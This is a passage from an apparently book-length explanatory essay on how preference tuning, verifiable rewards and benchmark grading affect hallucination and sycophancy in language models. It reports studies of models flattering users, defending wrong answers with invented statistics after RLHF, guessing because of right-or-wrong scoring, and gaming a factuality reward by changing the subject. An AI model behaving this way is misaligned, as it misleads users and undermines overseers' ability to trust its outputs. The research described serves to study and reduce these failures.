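Later studies measured more directly what raters reward. Much of this work concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from those features.

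An answer that matched the user's beliefs was more likely to win if the other features were equal, and this was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, but tuning can amplify a small preference. If an answer wins 56 per cent of comparisons and β is 0.1, tuning to the optimum turns starting odds of 1 to 1 into about 11 to 1.

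Sharma and colleagues then tested preferences between correcting a user's mistake and agreeing with it. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. For each prompt they prepared a short correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the short correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45 per cent of the time.

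The 95 per cent figure partly reflects a difference in quality between the answers. The short corrections explained nothing, while the researchers had chosen each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts because a similar reward model scored it highest. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer. There, the reward model generally favoured the truth but became unreliable on difficult subjects. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

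It is less clear how much of the sycophancy in finished models comes from preference tuning. Some forms increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, but they were already present at the start. Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute too. They add that the sycophancy remained, although a reward model that strongly discouraged it should have removed it.

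*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and more varied than the earlier work implied. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user's claims and whether those claims were valid, and its grades matched human judgements about 92 per cent of the time. They applied it to three sets of comparisons, shown here with the percentages of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable or the less agreeable of the two.

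| Dataset | Who compared the answers | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 |

The gaps were often largest when the user was right. For valid factual claims, the gaps were 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena users favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

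Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this as evidence against the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people like agreement. They also identify a subtler risk, that a model could learn to agree with users who are wrong even if no rater ever preferred a falsehood. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will have good reason to prefer answers that agree with the user, and the model may learn that agreement itself earns a reward.

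### Confident wording

Raters also use an answer's tone as a clue to its accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 answers and another group mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

The researchers then told several models to write in an assertive or a cautious style and again asked crowdworkers to mark errors. They also checked a subset of answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

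| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |

Crowdworkers rated assertive answers the most accurate of the three types and cautious answers the least, the exact reverse of the researchers' ranking. Cautious answers did better in the researchers' ranking partly because they tended to be shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased, but the difference is too large for a few debatable cases to explain.

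Assertiveness also correlated with perceived quality, at 0.68. This doesn't prove that confident wording causes high scores, because better answers may also sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found tentative evidence that preference tuning increases assertiveness. Llama 2, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. The models differed in many other ways, so preference tuning may not be the cause.

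*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's explanations were and how certain the model was internally. This suggests that a confident tone is a weak reason to trust an answer. However, the researchers had prompted for explanations at different levels of assertiveness, which would itself weaken the correlation, so a model's normal tone may be more informative than the figure suggests.

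### Answers that raters cannot check in time

These studies mostly compared existing answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether tuning a model on approval makes its errors harder to spot. In one task, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could compare correctness, human approval and the training reward, which are usually hard to separate.

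For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. They then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

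Approval rose by 9.4 points with the general reward model, 6.0 with the specialised one and 14.3 for programs, but correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the rate at which people accepted the wrong output rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the general reward model, from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with the specialised one, and from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent for programs. The tuned model defended some wrong answers with invented statistics and quotations, whereas its fabrications before tuning were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical.

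Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the set-up caused much of this effect. They reviewed the code and found that the reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, not the story. The language model received so little of the story that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were impossible to answer from it. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have recognised a correct answer. They also found that roughly a third of the programming prompts had been cut short.

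When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and reran the experiment with the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training as the reward increased. Their rerun also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. To separate these changes from the effect of the missing text, they restored the original cuts but kept the newer model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, and they tested only one of the three settings.

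The original study's lead author told the critics that the study had limited information deliberately, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help and that the study never mentions the restriction. They accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. They question how strong this incentive is when developers train on hired raters' judgements.

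The dispute makes the original figures unreliable as estimates of what ordinary preference tuning does. Still, the two sets of results suggest that access to the story matters for accuracy. With the story available, a reward model trained on preferences was enough to raise accuracy by 23 points, though nobody had programmed it to check answers. Without the story, the same kind of training taught the model little or nothing about answering correctly. Many factual questions resemble the second case. A reward model that scores an answer about a botanist's birthday usually has no record of the date to check, only the prompt, the answer and whatever it retained from its own training.

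### Raters with better instructions and tools

These may be faults in how developers collect preferences, which developers could correct by telling raters to check facts, giving them more time and a search engine, or hiring experts. Sharma and colleagues deliberately kept their crowdworkers from using the internet, so their experiment does not show how well people judge when they can look things up.

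Instructions alone may not be enough to make raters catch errors. Hosking and colleagues asked the crowdworkers who marked errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they still reported only about a fifth as many errors in normal answers as the researchers did. One reason may be that they spent too little time checking. Crowdworkers received £0.60 for examining two answers for seven kinds of error and typically earned over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with better incentives, or several raters for each answer.

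Developers can also make answers easier to check. In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT searched the web and cited references so that raters could judge its accuracy without doing all the research themselves. Ouyang and colleagues suggested combining this approach with InstructGPT's training. The reward would still depend on which answer the rater preferred, but the rater would have evidence available, as the reward model did in the corrected version of the story experiment.

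Another option is to change the reward model's instructions. Sharma and colleagues took Claude 2's reward model and, changing nothing else, added a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. They then used the reward model with and without this exchange to pick the best of several answers from an earlier Claude model. With the exchange, it consistently picked less sycophantic answers. On the misconceptions, it also picked truthful answers more often, although it did much worse than an imaginary reward model that always preferred the truth. This suggests that the reward model had learned something about which answers were truthful, but did not give it full weight without the added request.

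### AI raters and written principles

Developers increasingly have AI models make the comparisons. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers according to written principles, and its choices train the reward model. An AI rater is cheap, doesn't tire and can apply the same principle to every pair. The loss is the same, except that an AI's choice replaces a person's.

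Early uses of AI feedback did not necessarily concern accuracy. Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness, so the sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues found in it does not show how an AI rater would behave under principles that put accuracy first.

Principles that never mention truth can also have the unintended effect of making a model more or less willing to correct a false claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that would lead an AI judge to favour sycophantic answers, and selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They turned these into grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed a value, and used the judge's scores to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, by reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 2.95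 percentage points more often than those trained to suppress them. The effect is modest, given that the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published statements of how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in 2024, tells models to avoid factual errors and to express uncertainty when it matters. Its default ranking of answers, from best to worst, is: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. A rater who followed this ranking would reverse the majority's choice about the botanist, because it places the hedged true answer well above the confident false one.

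Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, concentrates on honesty. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and to express no more or less confidence than it has. A model with mistaken beliefs could follow both rules and still give the wrong birthday for the botanist. Anthropic also asks Claude to care about finding the truth and to follow the evidence, which comes closer to asking for accuracy.

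Both companies have described ways these texts enter training. When OpenAI released the first Model Spec, it planned to use the document as guidance for the researchers and raters who produce preference data, and said it was also working on ways for models to learn from the text directly. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to create training data, including example conversations, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. The example answers would enter through supervised fine-tuning, and the rankings through preference tuning.

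An AI that ranks answers by such a text still has to identify the correct one, and it may reward a misconception from its own training. Access to sources would help it for the same reason it helps a human rater.

### Whether the aim is in the instructions or the reward

InstructGPT's preference tuning aimed at accuracy only through the instructions given to raters. OpenAI told them to value truthfulness, although it had them put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data. The reward was a prediction of how those raters would rank an answer. Training on AI rankings that follow a constitution works the same way, except that the instructions may give honesty a higher priority and the AI rater can be shown them for every comparison.

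One objection is that this distinction does not matter if raters reliably prefer true answers. The reward model will then learn to score true answers highly, and the language model will become more accurate, whatever developers call the reward. This prediction is correct, because the raters' judgments would carry information about the facts into the reward.

Rewarding what raters approve differs from rewarding accuracy when the raters are wrong. Suppose nearly all of them believe the botanist's birthday is 3 May, and somebody finds a birth certificate showing 12 October. A program that compares answers with the certificate would immediately reward 12 October instead, but a reward model would continue to score 3 May higher until it was trained on new comparisons from raters who had learned of the discovery and changed their preferences.

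## Reinforcement learning against answers that can be checked

A reward is verifiable if a program can compute it by checking the model's answer, for example against a birth certificate. Since 2024, developers have regularly used such rewards in post-training, mostly for mathematics and code. This undermines the fifth premise of the sceptical argument, that pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning are the only stages of training.

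### One update on a multiplication problem

For each question, the model writes several answers and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable, and the others less. The best-known version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, give its formula for the advantage, the number that sets how strongly and in which direction training pushes an answer:

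advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers to 1,241 × 123, which GPT-3 got wrong. Their rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 152,643 (correct) | 1 | +1.73 |
| 152,543 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 151,643 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 14,812 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training raises the probability of every token in the first answer, including any working before the result, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three. Suppose the model can choose only among these four answers and gives each a probability of 25 per cent at the start. If one step adds a tenth of each answer's advantage to its score before the model converts scores into probabilities, the correct answer rises to about 30 per cent and each wrong one falls to about 23 per cent.

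Developers limit the size of these steps. In Li and Ng's set-up, a token in a good answer gets no further reward once it is 20 per cent more probable than when the model wrote it. A penalty also limits drift from the original model, as in preference tuning.

If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works best on questions that the model sometimes gets right. If a model has never seen a person's birthday and guesses four dates at random, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that one of them is right and produces an update. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, raises the probability of the written answer even if the model initially gave it a very low probability.

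### Which answers developers check

Checking against an answer key works for mathematics and for short factual questions, such as the year of a treaty, as long as somebody has recorded the answer.

Published recipes have mostly used questions that don't test factual recall. DeepSeek trained R1 with verifiable rewards on mathematics, code and similar reasoning problems. It included factual questions among the roughly 200,000 non-reasoning examples it used for supervised fine-tuning, and a later round of reinforcement learning used preference-based reward models to score responses to general requests. Ai2 rewarded Tülu 3 for answering mathematics problems correctly and for following instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. Its 2025 successor, Olmo 3, added code and general chat, with a language model grading the chat. Neither of Ai2's recipes had a separate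 category for recalling facts.

Developers can apply the same update to factual questions. Li and Ng trained models on a mixture of 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions that require combining several pieces of information from Wikipedia.

Longer answers are harder to check this way. A biography or an explanation of why a war began can be written correctly in many ways, so a program that compared answers with a single reference text would reject true answers that differ from it. A single score for the whole answer also could not show which sentences were false. Rewards for such answers have to be based on checking each statement separately.

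Where a reference answer exists, though, the reward depends on correctness. It is true that 1,241 × 123 is 152,643, so rewarding that answer rewards accuracy, though only in a field where a model can work out the answer instead of remembering it. The sceptical conclusion is therefore too broad to apply to all training, but the verifiable rewards in these recipes do rarely test recall of facts about the world.

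### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

A reward can depend on correctness and still encourage false statements. Kalai and colleagues make this argument about benchmarks, most of which give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, so even a random guess at a birthday, which earns an average of 1/365 of a point, scores better than abstaining.

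Their formal version makes few assumptions. The test-taker knows that grading is right-or-wrong and that at least one of a finite number of plausible answers is correct, but not which one. At least one answer must then have a probability above zero of being correct, so giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the subject. The same holds for a model that can search the web, whenever the search doesn't settle the question.

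The argument applies to a verifiable reward that uses the same scores. Suppose the model in the multiplication example had replied "I don't know" instead of 14,812. The reply would still have received a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.58, so training would have made it less probable, just like the wrong answers. If none of the four answers had been correct, there would have been no update. Training with this reward can therefore discourage abstaining but never encourage it.

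Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and training methods. Kalai and colleagues argue that this indirectly selects for models that guess, which is their main concern. OpenAI accepts in its summary of the work that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". Eight of the ten came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions.

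The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 5 or 6 points to a "fair" reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply with invented facts.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some barely measure factual recall. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether a model can repair software, and IFEval tests whether it can follow formatting instructions. But several of these benchmarks resemble the tasks in verifiable-reward training, so a developer who trains on such tasks and then uses these benchmarks to select models applies the same incentive twice.

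Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The comparison shows how grading can affect a ranking.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions it answered, GPT-5-thinking-mini got about 46 per cent right, compared with 24 per cent for o4-mini. A penalty of just 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

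This comparison shows that accuracy scores can favour the model that guesses more. It doesn't show that such scores caused o4-mini to guess, because the two models come from different generations and differ in many ways. OpenAI released the newer model despite its slightly lower accuracy, which shows that a developer can resist the incentive.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose charging for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with a probability p of being correct then earns this much on average:

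p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the developer sets L/(1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50 per cent requires a penalty of 1, 75 per cent requires 3, and 90 per cent requires 9. The September 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty for 75 per cent as 2, which contradicts its own formula. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67 per cent. Kalai and colleagues give the correct figure of 3 in the peer-reviewed version from 2026.

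Giving partial credit for abstaining creates the same incentive. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns t and an error earns 0, then subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the scores above. A model that gets 0.75 points for saying "I don't know" should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent confident.

The penalty also changes the group update. In the earlier example of a group with one correct answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know", a penalty of 1 makes the rewards 1, −1, −1 and 0. The advantage of "I don't know" rises from −0.58 to +0.30, so training would make the admission more probable, though by less than the correct answer, whose advantage is +1.51.

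Penalties for errors are an old idea. Some exams, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used them to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, and that developers should change the main benchmarks in this way instead of adding separate tests for hallucination. The right penalty depends on the use, since, as they note, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. No single level of caution is best for every penalty, so a model that isn't told the penalty has to guess how cautious to be. When the question states the penalty, the same model can do well whatever the penalty is.

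They tested this on SimpleQA with four reasoning models, using the method described earlier in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Each cell gives the average score without this method, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
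| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would reject the method for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but would adopt it for all four if they deducted a point for each error. Even without the method, stating the penalty improved every model's score, so the models adjusted their behaviour somewhat, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues report that with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the method, so each would have done better by refusing every question.

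The first two columns show how often each model guessed when nobody mentioned a penalty. Subtracting the second score from the first gives the share of wrong answers, which was about 28 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 44 for GPT-5, 47 for Grok 4 and 30 for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore left about a third of the questions unanswered, while Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly all of them. Models that face similar benchmarks evidently differ a lot in how readily they guess, so grading cannot be the only influence.

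Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as stylised. They report that the method also helps when the instructions state that errors carry no penalty, but in that condition the model used a different method, picking the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. This result therefore overstates the support for their proposal. They also acknowledge that users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. A model that adjusts well to stated penalties might still guess when a user asks a question without stating any.

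### Whether reasoning training harms factual recall

If right-or-wrong rewards favour guessing, models trained with them should abstain less and give both more correct and more wrong answers. OpenAI's April 2025 results on PersonQA, its test of facts about public figures, fit this pattern.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

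OpenAI said that o3 made more claims overall, which led to more correct claims and more incorrect ones. It attributed some of o4-mini's errors to its size, since smaller models have less world knowledge, and said that more research was needed. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 gave no definite answer to about 37 per cent of them and o3 to only about 8 per cent. But all three models were trained with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not publish a version of o3 without it, so the figures cannot show what caused the change.

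In May 2025, Li and Ng used three tests to compare models with and without this kind of training. TruthfulQA and HalluQA, a similar test in Chinese, measure how often a model's answers are truthful. In HaluEval, the model has to choose the correct answer from two options. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers for some of the models they tested.

| Models | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
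|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

Li and Ng conclude that reinforcement learning for reasoning significantly increases hallucination. The first three rows seem to support this, but the second and third are for "distilled" models, which learned by supervised fine-tuning on text that R1 had written, not by reinforcement learning. These models' results are at least as consistent with Schulman's prediction about small models that copy a more knowledgeable one.

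In the fourth row, by contrast, o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, though Li and Ng do not treat the two as a pair, and the models may differ in more than their reasoning training. DeepSeek's own results on SimpleQA also complicate the first row, since it reported that R1 answered 30.1 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 24.9 per cent for V3.

Some of the scores are also too low to be explained by ignorance alone. Random guessing on HaluEval would score about 50 per cent, but the distilled Qwen model scored 11.6 per cent, possibly because it often failed to give its choice in a form the grader could read. Neither HaluEval nor TruthfulQA mainly tests recall of obscure facts.

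Li and Ng offer three theoretical reasons why right-or-wrong rewards might lead to hallucination:

1. If correct answers are rare, most samples earn nothing and an occasional one earns a large update, so training is unstable.
2. To find correct answers, the model has to keep trying many different ones, which means continuing to produce false ones.
3. A model that is certain of a wrong answer never tries another, so it never receives a reward that would change its mind.

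The first reason needs a correction. Li and Ng write that the variance of the update is extremely high when the probability p of a correct answer is small, but in their own formula the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at one half and close to zero when p is small. The variance relative to the square of the average update does grow as p falls. It is proportional to (1 − p)/p, which is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right once in a hundred attempts. The third reason explains why training might fail to remove a false belief, but not why hallucination would increase, since a model stuck in this way was already wrong.

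More recent evidence suggests that reasoning models do not have to guess. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer more than half of the questions in SimpleQA, and Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons. OpenAI has not published enough about these models' training to show whether a different reward, different data or something else made them more cautious.

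The results so far do not show that reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes a model forget facts. In two of the comparisons, o3 answered more factual questions correctly than o1, and R1 more than V3. The clearer risk is that the model will answer questions it should have declined, as the grading argument implies.

### Checking each step of the reasoning

A reward for the final answer can also reinforce false statements in the reasoning before it. Suppose the question is which country Marie Curie was born in, and the model reasons, "Curie was born in Kraków. Kraków is in Poland." The final answer, Poland, is correct, but she was born in Warsaw. If only the final answer is checked, this response would get the full reward, and training would make the false sentence about Kraków more probable.

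Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and found that most of R1's errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. Because they selected only cases in which R1 did worse, the result doesn't show how often reasoning helps.

Their solution, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), checks every sentence of the reasoning against passages from Wikipedia. An automated checker gives a sentence 1 point if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, which covers remarks such as "Wait". The total reward is:

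reward = 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0, + average score of the sentences

If the passages say only that Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland, the first sentence in the example scores −1 and the second scores 0. The total reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

FSPO then adjusts the advantage separately for each sentence, whereas training normally pushes every token in a response in the same direction. If the evidence contradicts a sentence in an otherwise good response, FSPO reverses that sentence's advantage, so training makes it less probable. Training also makes a supported sentence more probable, even if the response as a whole did badly. The model can therefore learn even when every final answer in the group is wrong, as long as the sentences differ in how well the evidence supports them.

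Li and Ng trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in this way. Qwen2.5-7B-Base had the best results. Its score rose from 38.2 to 58.4 per cent on TruthfulQA, from 48.0 to 83.0 on HaluEval and from 39.5 to 52.0 on HalluQA. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 65.2 to 89.5.

These figures compare the trained model with one that had no post-training, so much of the gain could have come from ordinary reinforcement learning. Li and Ng therefore trained two other versions on the same questions, one with a reward for the final answer only and one with the combined reward but no adjustment for individual sentences. FSPO did better than both versions on HaluEval and on a set of harder mathematics problems. Adding factual questions improved HaluEval scores up to 2,000 questions, but the scores were mediocre with 4,000 or 8,000, and mathematics scores fell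 with 8,000.

The sentence scores measure faithfulness to the passages, so they reward accuracy only to the extent that the passages are accurate and the checker reads them correctly. The method also needs relevant evidence for every training question, so Li and Ng applied it to questions built from Wikipedia but used ordinary rewards for mathematics.

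## Rewards built to measure factual accuracy

An answer key cannot cover long answers such as biographies, so researchers have built rewards that split an answer into statements, look for evidence about each one and count how many the evidence supports. FSPO did this for the sentences in a model's reasoning, while most of the methods below check the final answer.

### Checking a biography claim by claim

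Suppose a model writes three sentences about the imaginary botanist: "She was born in Leeds in 1958. She studied at Edinburgh and later discovered three species of moss. She was one of the most inspiring scientists of her generation."

A checker extracts the claims and searches for evidence about each one. A language model then reads the results and assigns each claim a label.

| Claim | Evidence found | Label |
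|---|---|---|
| She was born in 1958 | An obituary gives 1958 | Supported |
| She was born in Leeds | The obituary gives York | Not supported |
| She studied at Edinburgh | A university page lists her | Supported |
| She discovered three species of moss | Nothing | Not supported |

Precision is the number of supported claims, S, divided by the total number of claims, T. Here it is 2/4, or 0.5. Recall is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the facts that belong in the biography. Checkers instead choose a number K of supported claims to expect from a good answer:

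recall = min(1, S/K)

If K is 5, recall is 0.4. The usual combined score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.44 in this example.

The claim about moss may be true, but the checker gives it the same label as the false birthplace because it found no support for either.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compares three widely used checkers. FActScore (2023) breaks a text into "atomic facts" that each contain one piece of information, but its extraction method is specific to biographies. SAFE (2024) handles other subjects, replaces vague references such as "she" with names, and drops claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could confirm, so it would ignore the botanist's third sentence. A checker that counted the sentence and found no support for it would lower precision to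 0.4. VeriScore omits SAFE's relevance step because that step discarded many verifiable claims. As a result, VeriScore gives credit for a true claim even if it has nothing to do with the question.

### Ranking answers by factual precision

The simplest way to train on such a score is to use it in place of a rater. FactTune, from 2023, has a model write several answers to a prompt, scores them with FActScore, and pairs them, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. It then trains the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. If one biography has 9 supported claims out of 10 and another has 6 out of 10, training favours the first, even if people would have liked the second more.

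In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared FactTune with their own method. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, FactTune reduced the rate of wrong answers by Skywork-OR1, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, from 76 to 43 per cent. But refusals rose from 21 to 56 per cent, and the figures imply that the number of correct answers fell from seven of the 300 to one. The result shows that a model can make fewer errors without gaining knowledge, though SimpleQA is not a natural test of FactTune, which was designed for longer answers.

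FLAME (2024) reported that supervised fine-tuning on other people's answers can teach a model to state facts it has not learned, and that preference tuning for following instructions can make it even less factual. In its results for Llama 2 70B, precision on biographies was 44.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 42.3 per cent after ordinary preference tuning.

FLAME changes both stages for prompts that ask for facts. It uses the model's own answers as demonstrations, which avoids introducing unfamiliar facts, and then treats the more factually precise answer in each pair as the preferred one. For other prompts, it uses human demonstrations and a reward for following instructions. After training, precision on biographies was 47.9 per cent, 5.6 points higher than with the ordinary pipeline. A judge preferred FLAME's answers 51.2 per cent of the time, so they appeared to be no less helpful.

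In the published scores, the gain came from the choice of demonstrations for fine-tuning. Precision was 49.5 per cent after the modified fine-tuning alone. Preference tuning then lowered it by 1.6 points even with factual precision in the ranking, though the drop was smaller than with the original ranking.

FactAlign, also from 2024, labels individual answers as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing pairs. An answer is desirable if its F1 score from SAFE is above the model's own average. FactAlign also labels each sentence, and the loss adds the two parts together:

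loss = loss on whole answers + λ × loss on sentences

Training can discourage a single false sentence in an otherwise good biography. FactAlign repeats this training with fresh answers as the model changes. It reports a gain of 24.8 F1 points for Gemma 2B, a small model.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Reinforcement learning needs a much faster checker than FactTune and FLAME do, because it scores answers as the model writes them rather than before training starts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran the steps of VeriScore in parallel and cut the average time to check an answer from two minutes to less than five seconds. The checker needed 32 graphics processors of its own.

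Chen and colleagues at Meta started the project partly because existing reasoning models did badly on long answers. Across six benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7 per cent precision, compared with 55.0 for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B averaged 38.3 per cent, compared with 51.4 for Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and code had given too little attention to factuality, but they did not test this explanation.

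Their reward has three terms:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The reward's first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

The reward includes a relevance term because a model can score well on the other terms by changing the subject. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

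Even without the detail term, the formula favours longer answers. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 8/11, or 0.73, while one with 16 out of 20 scores 16/21, or 0.76, although both have a precision of 80 per cent. Suppose the model is considering one more claim, which has a probability p of being supported. The claim raises the expected score if:

(S + p)/(T + 2) > S/(T + 1), which simplifies to p > S/(T + 1)

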